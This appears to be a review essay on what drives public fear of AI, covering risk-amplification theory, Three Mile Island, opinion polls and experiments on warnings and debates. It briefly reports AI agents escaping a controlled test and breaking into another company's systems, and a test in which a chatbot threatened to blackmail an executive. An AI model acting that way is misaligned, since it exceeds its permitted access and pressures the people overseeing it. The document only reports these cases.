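Scholars most often blame fiction for the fear of superintelligence. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews with 25 academics in the summer of 2020 about the stories people tell about AI. The academics described two common frightening stories, in which a superintelligent AI takes over or AI threatens a person's own livelihood or safety. The hopeful stories either promised too much or treated AI as magic. All the interviewees considered this polarisation unhelpful,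 and in almost every case they attributed it to journalists, science-fiction writers or large technology companies seeking attention. Stories about AI doing dull household jobs attract less advertising, so fewer people tell them.

Chubb and colleagues note that they studied experts' beliefs about these stories, not the stories themselves. They also did not measure how audiences responded, and evidence on that is thin. In *Fearing the Robot Apocalypse*, Lemay, Basnet and Doleck (2020) concluded that AI anxiety reflects both the practical effects of automation and popular images of killer robots. But they surveyed only 65 students at one American college, and they examined the students' attitudes to technology, not which films had influenced them.

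### The objection that film and hype explain the fear

Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), in *Are the robots taking over?*, argue that a lack of education about AI is one of the biggest causes of fear of it. They begin with the 2004 film *I, Robot*, about a robot rebellion, and claim that such stories have fuelled "mass hysteria" about doomsday. As evidence, they cite the nearly 34,000 people who signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They add that the media exaggerate what AI can do, as with predictions that self-driving cars would be everywhere by 2020. Two of the three work at Holistic AI, a company that would benefit from wider adoption of AI, though this does not make their argument wrong.

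They are right that people often confuse AI with robots and that predictions about technology are often too early. Their use of forecasts is less convincing. They call the threat low because superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 0.38% and AI experts put it at 3%. With eight billion people alive, a 3% chance of extinction amounts to an expected 240 million deaths, and even 0.38% amounts to 30 million. A well-informed person could accept either forecast and still be afraid. Their preferred remedy, education, again relies on the deficit model, but the guests at the Harvard event mostly raised their estimates after learning more.

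The timing also counts against film as the main cause of the recent rise in concern. *2001: A Space Odyssey* appeared in 1968 and *The Terminator* in 1984, but the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI did not greatly exceed the share more excited than concerned until after 2021. Films that had been around for decades cannot explain that change by themselves. The films may instead have determined what people pictured once they had other reasons to worry. The origin of a fear does not show whether it is justified, since a person can learn about a real danger from a bad film.

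In 2026, people had news from inside the AI industry to respond to as well as films. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% of respondents in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and stricter safety standards. Earlier that month, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic had publicly quit over the danger of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance of extinction at more than 10% within the next decade. The poll shows that arguments from inside the field reached most of the public, though not that they persuaded people.

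An internet forum post, *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, claims that frightening behaviour by real AI systems also changes minds. Its main example is Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that became hostile to some users in 2023. The post names two sceptics who became more worried afterwards. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, still denied that such chatbots were truly intelligent, but grew more concerned about the dangers because companies were releasing them so hastily. Russ Roberts, who presents an economics podcast, seemed to be persuaded by a guest's gentle explanation of the risk. By its own account, the post is not based on a systematic review, and two professional commentators are weak evidence about the public.

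### The social amplification of risk

Slovic's two dimensions describe how one person judges one hazard, so they do not explain why some accidents that kill nobody change a whole industry while others that kill dozens are soon forgotten. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), which Slovic co-authored, proposed a framework to explain this. The term "amplification" comes from communications theory, in which a transmitter can strengthen or weaken a signal before sending it on.

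The process starts with a signal, which may be an accident, a leaked document or a scientist's warning. Its importance depends on what people take it to mean for the future. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm, because people understand trains and know they sometimes crash. But a small accident in a nuclear reactor or a recombinant DNA laboratory may cause great alarm, because it suggests that nobody understands the system and that worse is coming. One example from Kasperson and colleagues is an official who resigns on grounds of conscience. The public may infer that the managers are hiding the danger and cannot be trusted. The Anthropic researcher's resignation, 38 years after their paper, fits this description closely.

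Scientists, journalists, campaigners, officials and friends then pass the signal on, each dropping some details and adding others. Kasperson and colleagues list four features of the information that can increase alarm: how much of it there is, how much experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what images its wording brings to mind ("dump" sounds worse than "disposal facility"). A large volume of reports can increase alarm even when they are accurate and balanced, because repeated coverage keeps people's attention on one risk and away from others. Disputes between experts can raise concern about a hazard people already fear, because they suggest that nobody knows the facts. Kasperson and colleagues also doubt that reassuring claims can undo the effect of frightening ones, and they cite the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

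People's responses depend partly on whom they talk to. Friends and co-workers help someone decide whether a report is worth worrying about, and once the answer becomes part of a group's general outlook, contrary facts have little effect. These conversations can spread calm as easily as alarm. Kasperson and colleagues admitted that researchers knew relatively little about these informal networks.

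The public's response to a risk can have secondary effects. Customers may stop buying a product, politicians may pass laws, and neighbouring industries may suffer. After bacteria contaminated a Swiss cheese, Vacherin Mont d'Or, Switzerland ordered the destruction of 200 tons of it. French producers of the same cheese were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption then fell by more than 25%, including consumption of their cheese. The opposite process, attenuation, leaves people less worried than the harm warrants. The 1988 paper gave smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt as examples.

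An "amplified" reaction is not necessarily an exaggerated one. Kasperson and colleagues thought that a public reaction could correct a technical assessment that had left something out, such as whether the managers were competent. The framework's more serious weakness is that it can accommodate almost any outcome, because a strong public reaction counts as amplification and a weak one as attenuation. Kasperson and colleagues called the framework fledgling and left open whether it would ever predict which events cause alarm.

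### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open in a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. Operators misunderstood the problem and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted. The containment building held in most of the radioactive material.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the Three Mile Island accident gave about two million people nearby an average dose of 1 millirem above the area's natural background of 100 to 125 millirem a year. The extra dose was roughly what residents normally receive in three or four days. A minority of epidemiologists have argued that people downwind received more than the official figures suggest, and the dispute has not fully ended. Kasperson and colleagues took the mainstream view that the release was unlikely to kill anyone.

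The accident alarmed people despite the low radiation dose, because the industry had presented such an accident as extremely unlikely and the operators had not understood what was going on. Reports then spread that a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor could explode within two days and blow off its top. The experts who feared this had miscalculated, but by the time they found the mistake, people around the world had heard the warning. The governor advised only pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, but about 144,000 people left the area, far more than the advice covered.

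By coincidence, *The China Syndrome* had reached American cinemas twelve days before the Three Mile Island accident. In the film, a television crew witnesses a near-disaster at a nuclear plant whose owners conceal safety faults, and an expert warns that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. Many Americans therefore already had a picture of a meltdown, and of a dishonest power company, in mind when the news broke. The availability heuristic depends on such images, but the film and the accident came so close together that national opinion polls cannot separate their effects. The accident would have been major news anyway, and it may have kept the film from being just another thriller.

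Americans became more hostile to nuclear power after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In the mid-1970s, most polls found more people in favour of building new plants than against. Opposition jumped in the weeks after the accident and eased somewhat when coverage died down, but by the early 1980s opponents outnumbered supporters. The sociologist Allan Mazur argued that the amount of coverage had itself shaped the issue. The accident was not the only cause of the change, because support had already begun to slip before 1979.

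The accident had serious secondary effects. According to Kasperson and colleagues, it devastated the company that owned the plant and led to stricter regulation and reduced operation of reactors worldwide. It may even have made people more worried about chemical factories and genetic engineering. Operators around the world also shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, which could have increased the danger because these are by far the riskiest stages of operation. President Carter's commission on the accident concluded that its main effect on health had been mental distress, most of it short-lived.

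### The Hugging Face incident and the polls

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither company knew at first.

In Kasperson and colleagues' terms, this should have been a strong signal. One of their examples is news that chemicals have spread beyond a waste site's boundary, from which people conclude that the managers are not in control. People could draw the same conclusion when AI agents leave a test and enter another company's computers, even if the break-in causes little direct damage.

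Reuters/Ipsos polls appear to show a response. In September 2026, 39% of Americans said that AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the question was first asked in March. Reuters' report, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), soon appeared on the website of a Bangladeshi news outlet, which is a good example of relaying. The figure was a new high, but the question was about AI's impact on society, not anxiety, and a reader who saw only the headline would not learn that the rise was three points.

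A rise of three points may be due to chance in who answered. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll had the same number and both were simple random samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points.

The true change could therefore plausibly be anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven. If opinion had not changed, two such polls would still differ by three points or more about 12% of the time. The real margin is probably somewhat wider because pollsters weight their samples to match the population. A "new high" is also less remarkable in a short series. If Ipsos had asked the question every month from March to September and opinion had stayed the same, the September result would still have had a one-in-seven chance of being the highest.

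None of this shows that the public ignored the incident. With samples of this size, a poll has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about five points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. To have the same 80% chance of detecting a three-point change, Ipsos would need to interview about 4,000 people each time.

Even a clear rise between August and September would reveal little about the incident's effect, because the August poll came after the disclosure. Some respondents had presumably already reacted to it, and by September they had also heard about the resignation at Anthropic and the companies' calls for a slowdown. A useful comparison would need the same question asked in early July and again in August. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in June found that half of Americans feared they or someone in their household could lose a job to AI, according to London Mercury's *Reuters/Ipsos poll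 finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*. That question was about work, so its result cannot serve as the baseline.

Quinnipiac asked the same question about harm in people's daily lives in March, before the incident, and in September, after it. The answers barely changed, but a new fear of losing control of AI would not necessarily show up in answers to that question.

No later result for the Reuters/Ipsos question had appeared by mid-November. The 57% who called AI bad for society in October's ABC/Post poll is not directly comparable with the 39% in September's Reuters/Ipsos poll. Half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or gave no answer, while almost everyone in the ABC/Post poll chose between good and bad. Only 11% of Reuters/Ipsos respondents had a positive view, a far lower share than in the ABC/Post poll.

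In the ABC/Post poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems. This may be the best hint that the incident made an impression, since the news had given people a recent example of such hacking. But people were worried about hacking long before July, and the poll has no earlier figure for comparison.

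## What written warnings do to readers

Experiments can isolate the effect of a single warning, which polls can't do. Researchers have given people headlines, articles, arguments and short stories about the dangers of AI and then asked for their views. On average, readers saw AI as slightly more dangerous afterwards. Researchers have rarely checked whether this change lasted a month.

### Five headlines

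The largest of these tests comes from Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

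Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. People who had read about existential risk gave catastrophic outcomes higher ratings than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. A quarter of a point is about 6% of the scale's range, and an average rises by that much if one reader in four moves up one point and the rest don't change.

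On a ten-point scale in June, the difference was 0.31 points, only about 3% of the scale, and it may have been due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three of 69 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests. The adjustment raised the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect) from 0.04 to 0.25. Both five-point results remained statistically significant after the adjustment.

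The control group read no headlines, so some of the effect may come from reading any news about AI, whatever its message. Participants could also easily guess the study's purpose from five alarming headlines in a row, so demand effects are possible. And they rated what AI could do, which is closer to judging probability than to reporting anxiety.

Even participants who had just read about catastrophe considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones. More surprisingly, participants expected both kinds of risk to have a roughly equal impact if they occurred. The scale may have hidden a difference, since someone who rates mass unemployment 9 out of 10 can rate extinction only one point higher.

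### The distraction hypothesis

Hoes and Gilardi wanted to test what they call the distraction hypothesis, the claim that warnings about a speculative catastrophe draw attention away from the harm AI already does. In 2023, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, prominent critics of the AI industry, argued in *Scientific American* for focusing on real harm rather than "end-of-humanity hype". An editorial in *Nature* that year also urged people to stop talking about doomsday, and suggested that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

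In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) replies that people can care about both kinds of risk, and that any sensible regulation of AI has to deal with both. He also argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously, so *Nature*'s editors would have needed very strong evidence to dismiss the risk of extinction. He accepts that time and money are limited. But his argument is about what people should pay attention to, and it doesn't settle whether learning about extinction risk makes readers less concerned about bias or job losses.

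The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. Adjusted p-values are in brackets.

| Rating of immediate harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | not reported | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | not reported | not reported | +0.14 (0.56) |
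| Their impact if they occur (1 to 10) | not reported | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |

Six of these seven numbers are positive, whereas they should be negative if the headlines distracted people. The exception is the fall in perceived impact in May, which was just short of significance at the 5% level after adjustment. A plausible explanation is that a biased hiring program seems less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity.

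The fall did not recur in June, when Hoes and Gilardi had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of just one. June's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which rules out a fall as large as May's but not a small one. The title's claim that these narratives "do not distract" is therefore a little too strong. In the University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was more careful, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

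The experiments also don't test whether warnings about extinction displace other subjects in newspapers and legislatures, which is part of the critics' complaint. Front-page space and legislative time are limited, so this could happen even if readers care no less about those other subjects.

### Longer warnings

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave participants seven or eight pages to read, much more than five headlines, which take a minute or two. Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans with no background in computer science and asked for their views on AI before and after they read three articles, each followed by a comprehension test. They excluded people who got more than two of the nine test questions wrong, which left 815 participants.

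Of these, 97 were in what the researchers called the Doomsday condition. They read excerpts from a white paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about the technology, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which its chatbot threatened to blackmail an executive. The other 718 read neutral articles, either about the language models behind chatbots or about recommendation systems, which suggest films and products.

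| Topic (five-point scales) | Same question before and after? | Doomsday readers | Change | Change in the four neutral groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How positive AI's impact on society is | Yes | 2.25 to 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| How much safety testing can achieve | No | 2.17 to 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Whether humans could lose control of AI | No | 3.21 to 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

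Hou and colleagues judged these changes with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data would be if the text had an effect with how probable they would be if it had none. The Bayes factor was about 37 for trust in safety testing, meaning the data were about 37 times more probable if there was an effect, and about 147,000 for AI's impact on society. For loss of control, it was 0.68, which slightly favours no effect, but Hou and colleagues treat anything between one third and 3 as inconclusive.

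A Bayes factor of 37 multiplies the odds a reader gave an effect beforehand by 37. A sceptic who started at 1 to 10 would end up at 3.7 to 1, or a probability of about 79%. The Bayes factor itself depends on how large an effect the researchers expected if there was one. They assumed that any effect had about a two-in-three chance of being smaller than half a step in either direction, and about a one-in-twenty chance of being larger than a full step.

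Participants seemed slightly less worried about loss of control after reading about machines that escape human control, probably because the questions changed. Before the reading, they said whether they agreed with mild statements, such as that humans may become too reliant on AI for important decisions. Afterwards, they responded to stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced systems. Someone could easily agree with the first statement and doubt the second without having changed her mind.

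The neutral groups are a useful comparison because they answered the same two sets of questions, and Hou and colleagues had assigned people to groups at random. Agreement fell in every group, but it fell least among the Doomsday readers. They ended up about 0.15 and 0.27 of a step more worried about losing control than the two groups that read neutral articles about language models. This pattern is suggestive but not an established effect, because Hou and colleagues tested the Doomsday group only against its own earlier answers.

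By the same comparison, the other two effects are larger, at about half a step each. The result for AI's social impact is more reliable because participants answered the same question both times. Half a step is about twice the effect Hoes and Gilardi found, but they asked different questions, so this doesn't show that longer warnings work twice as well.

Overall, the evidence favoured the Doomsday articles having little or no effect on readers' views about whether AI would replace human workers, with a Bayes factor of about 7 for no effect.

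### Human-like wording and menacing pictures

Hou and colleagues had added the Doomsday group mainly to check that one reading session could change anyone's views. Their main aim was to test critics' claim that phrases like "the AI thinks" lead people to overestimate what AI systems can do and fear them more. They wrote two versions of each set of neutral articles. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other mentioned only "the mechanisms behind them".

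The wording made little difference. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including loss of control. The evidence was inconclusive on the remaining outcome, whether AI would become as good as human teachers.

Hou and colleagues also asked participants to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and found that Doomsday readers used more human-like language after reading than before. They call this evidence strong, but its Bayes factor was 2.67, below their own threshold of 3 for even moderate evidence. The effects of human-like language could also build up over years of exposure, and an experiment lasting 38 minutes on average can't detect that.

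Pictures may have as little effect as wording. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an older experiment in a nationally representative survey, compared texts that presented AI as social progress with texts that presented it as a Pandora's box. People who read the hopeful version were more supportive of AI. Adding a picture of a menacing AI from a film had no effect on opinion. This is some evidence against the idea that films cause people's fears, although a still image is a poor substitute for a whole film.

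### Stories and arguments

A warning may have more effect if it describes one person's suffering. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues tested this with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each participant read one short story about a harm from AI, such as a deepfake or a biased facial recognition system. Some stories followed a single victim, and others used statistics to describe the same problem. Concern rose after every story, but it rose more after those about a single victim, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

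The comparison between the two versions is more convincing than the rise itself, because any demand effect should apply equally to both. Extinction has no victims yet, which is a difficulty for campaigners. Ward and colleagues partly got around this with an invented story, set in the future, about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, which was the most compelling of all.

Arguments seem to have less effect than stories, at least on people's estimates of the risk. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes informal polls of about 570 Americans. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out humanity or take away most of its power, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated the chance again. In the main poll of 500 people, 65% gave the same answer both times, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The average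 rose by about 1.3%. By contrast, Kestin and Soares found that 60% of newcomers to the subject at their Harvard event raised their estimates.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute substantially to music. Participants found it more compelling than most of the real arguments, though it was among the least effective at raising their estimates. People who call an argument compelling may therefore mean very little by it. The argument from expert opinion was the least effective of all. It included experts' estimate of around 5% for the chance of extinction, and a commenter suggested that people who had started with a higher number may have moved down towards it. The average estimate in these polls was 24%, so the experts' figure could well have reassured some participants.

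In the first poll, of about 40 people, the researchers listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. When the researchers removed the counterarguments in later polls, estimates tended to rise. AI Impacts calls the project "small and scrappy", and the differences between the polls might have other causes. Still, the results suggest that a warning can lose its effect, or even backfire, when readers see the objections beside it, as they often would in a newspaper or a debate.

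### Asking readers whether they changed

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson reports much larger effects. He gave 100 people one of four short texts about AI risk, and 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophe. They spent an average of three minutes on the whole survey. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, concludes that changing public opinion this way is highly feasible.

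His pilot is weak evidence for that conclusion. Twenty of the participants were his friends and family, and there was no control group. He didn't ask how concerned people were before they read the text, only whether it had affected their concern afterwards. He also offered three answers for "more" (slightly, moderately and much) but only one for "less". A question like this encourages people to report a change, and some may do so to be polite. When AI Impacts asked for a number before and after, most people gave the same number both times.

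Wilson also misreads an effect size of 0.228 as evidence that the texts had a moderate impact on concern. It measures how much the four groups differed from one another, and those differences were not statistically significant. A story about gradually losing control of AI had the highest average score, but with only 25 readers per text, that could easily be chance.

Newer message tests are mostly designed to find out what would win support for action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people with the aim of mobilising the public. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports focus groups' reactions to arguments for safety rules. Neither is therefore a good measure of how much a warning changes concern.

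### How long the effect lasts

All of these experiments measured people's views in the same session in which they read the AI warnings. The closest evidence on what happens to those views later comes from research on persuasion about other subjects.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot that tried to persuade them. Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message. The conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than the message, depending on the model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversations' immediate effect remained. The effect of a written text might fade faster or more slowly.

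Much less of the persuasive effect remains over longer periods. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with 2,782 people five to ten months after a persuasive conversation. Those who had talked to an AI retained about 14% of the original effect, while the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In a separate study of charitable donations, neither AI nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

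If Hoes and Gilardi's quarter-step effect faded at similar rates, about 0.1 of a step would remain after a month and about 0.035 after ten months, which is equivalent to one reader in 29 moving up one step. This is only an illustration, since a warning about AI may fade differently from an argument about taxes. News about AI could remind readers of the warning, or they could forget it because it has nothing to do with their daily lives.

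Detecting effects this small also requires large samples. If individual answers typically differ from the average by about one step, a researcher needs about 1,600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 steps, and about 13,000 for an effect of 0.035 steps. Even Hoes and Gilardi's June experiment had only about 1,200 people per group, assuming equal groups, and many of them would have dropped out before a follow-up.

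Outside an experiment, people rarely read one warning and then nothing else about AI for a month. In September 2026, an American who followed the news would have seen several, along with the president's claim that the warnings were a hoax. The effects of repeated warnings might accumulate, or people might get used to them. An experiment with a single text can't show which happens, and none of the researchers gave the same readers a second warning weeks after the first.

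## Talks, debates and one-to-one conversations

Talks and conversations let people answer back, which written warnings do not. Researchers have occasionally measured how these exchanges affect listeners' views. The results range from a clear rise in estimated risk after one evening to almost no agreement after two months.

### What campaigners do in person

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, warns about superintelligence. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. A book gives respectable institutions a reason to host its author, even if they might hesitate to host a protest. In March 2026, Harvard's science division, its library and the Harvard Book Store jointly hosted a talk by Soares and advertised it to academics and the store's mailing list.

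Other campaigners approach strangers directly. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes a gathering of the campaign group PauseAI where volunteers made signs, trained in lobbying and heard how local organisers had recruited at festivals. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, and argues that campaigners should not open with extinction.

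ControlAI, another campaign group, concentrates on politicians. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes briefing more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, usually with a colleague. ControlAI claims that about half of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign. That is impressive for a team of fewer than 15 people, but it is poor evidence that the briefings changed minds. Lawmakers who accept a meeting may already be sympathetic, and the figure doesn't account for their earlier views.

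Campaigners also write advice for supporters who want to talk to friends. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends starting from shared values, such as wanting technology to work as intended, and replacing "existential risk" with "human extinction" or "worst-case outcomes". It advises supporters to listen first, admit uncertainty, mention real incidents and tell the story of how they became interested. The guide also advises them to offer some hope, because a listener who hears only the threat is likely to feel hopeless. It suggests mentioning that ordinary people can write to their representatives, which is an appeal to efficacy.

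The Center for AI Safety warns against treating the listener as a "potential convert", but it also suggests using her other worries as "natural entry points", so that a conversation about unemployment leads to one about humans losing control. A listener who notices this may still feel that she is being recruited. *Cheat sheet*, a guide for citizens meeting legislators, gives similar advice on building a relationship, such as accepting an offer of coffee, and recommends trying out new arguments on legislators' staff. It adds that a few reactions are too small a sample to prove anything.

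### The Harvard event

On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, arguing that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who works on science education in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and from people in AI safety. He asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to make safe than earlier kinds of AI, since they learn from human writing and may understand human values better. The audience heard counterarguments, but from a moderator who also had to draw out Soares's case.

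Kestin and Soares gave the audience the same anonymous questionnaire before and after the event. The main question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares used each range's midpoint to calculate averages. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 129 completed the first questionnaire and 113 the second. The before and after answers could be matched for 89 people.

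Among those 89, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. It went up for 29 people, down for 6 and stayed the same for 54. Some people will change their answer whenever a researcher asks twice, so the direction of the changes is more informative than their number. In AI Impacts' main poll on written arguments, 35% of people changed their estimate, close to the 39% at Harvard, but only 57% of the changes were upward, compared with 83% at Harvard.

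| How much people had heard about the subject before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One person had heard nothing at all.)

Newcomers changed their estimates most, and they had not started with lower estimates than the others. Their confidence in their answers also rose most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole sample. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, but this could be chance. If experts were as likely to raise their estimate as people who had heard a great deal, there would still be about an 8% chance that none of the ten would do so.

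Participants rated their prior familiarity only after the event, which may have exaggerated the pattern. Those who had just heard several surprising arguments might have rated their earlier knowledge lower, and those who heard nothing new might have rated it higher.

Confidence rose along with the estimates, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. That may be right, but a fluent speaker with bad arguments could produce the same result. They were also measuring the effect of their own event. There was no control group, and the audience could easily guess what answers Soares hoped for, although anonymity should have reduced the pressure to please him.

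The audience was also unusual. Its average estimate was about 50% before Soares spoke, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The researchers were not asked to assume that companies would be largely unimpeded, which probably explains some of the difference.

A simple calculation shows how much the result depends on the people whose answers Kestin and Soares could not match. If everyone else in the room kept the same estimate, the average change for all 180 was:

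6.4 × 89 / 180 ≈ 3.2 percentage points.

This figure is cautious, but it isn't the lowest possible one, because the other 91 people could have lowered their estimates. To cancel the rise completely, they would have had to lower them by more than six points on average. That seems unlikely after such a talk, so the event probably raised the room's average estimate that evening. The questionnaire covered only probability, confidence and priority, so it is unknown whether the event also frightened anyone.

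### The Munk Debate

A formal debate gives opponents as much time as the people warning of danger, whereas at Harvard one speaker made the case and a moderator tested it. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* describes a sold-out debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023 on the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio argued for the motion. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

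Von Wendt (2023) describes the debate in detail in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, though he strongly favoured Tegmark and Bengio. Each speaker had six minutes to open, followed by rebuttals, about 40 minutes of discussion and closing statements. Bengio said he had long considered superhuman AI remote but had changed his mind after ChatGPT and GPT-4. LeCun accepted that superintelligence was possible and argued that engineers would keep it docile. Mitchell dismissed the danger as ungrounded speculation that distracted from present harms. LeCun and Mitchell therefore gave listeners two incompatible reasons to vote against the motion.

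Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed, and 92% said the debate might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. The recording showed 61% in favour, but the official result was 64% in favour and 36% against. Global Nerdy reports that the opponents won by gaining 4% of the vote. The published totals show a gain of three points, and the difference is probably due to rounding.

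The number of people who replied by email is unknown. If 500 randomly chosen audience members had replied, the margin of error on the final 64% would have been about four points, enough to explain the whole change. Those who replied may also have differed from those who didn't. The debate is therefore weak evidence that hearing both sides reduces concern, but it does suggest that two hours with two leading advocates of concern did not make the audience much more concerned.

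According to a summary published by Munk Debates (2023), only 3% of the audience changed their opinions. The votes don't support this, because they show only the net change. If 20% of the audience had moved to the opponents' side and 17% had moved the other way, the totals would be the same.

Von Wendt suspects that the opponents benefited from making familiar points, such as that people have always feared new technology, while the case for concern was harder to follow. He also thinks that Mitchell's firm dismissal made LeCun look moderate. He admits this is speculation, and one reader replied that LeCun and Mitchell simply had the better arguments.

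### Newer debates

An audience can move much further when the subject is less stark than extinction. In *A Free Press Debate on Artificial Intelligence in San Francisco*, 900 people heard two pairs of speakers argue over whether truth would survive AI. At the start, 68% thought it would. The Free Press, which organised the debate, says the pessimists then persuaded 23% of the audience to switch to their side. It does not give the number who switched the other way, so the net change was presumably smaller.

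Debate votes also depend on which answers the audience can choose. At a debate in British Columbia on whether AI would enhance or diminish human experience, people could vote that they were uncertain, and nearly half did so in the opening vote. Only 18% expected AI to diminish human experience, yet when asked to describe their feelings in one word, people most often chose "scary" (Castanet's *Debaters, audience test AI's influence on the human experience*). The Munk Debate's published totals don't include an undecided share. If many of its voters were similarly unsure, a small shift could come from people who guessed differently the second time.

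Debates about superintelligence have become a regular form of outreach. Liron Shapira started his online show, Doom Debates, in 2024. In November 2025, Tegmark debated the policy researcher Dean Ball on the show, arguing for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it (Doom Debates, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, 2025). *Doom Debates State of the Show 2026* (Shapira, 2026) puts their estimates of the danger at 90% and 0.01%. But a viewer who considered the danger serious could still side with Ball if she thought a ban would fail.

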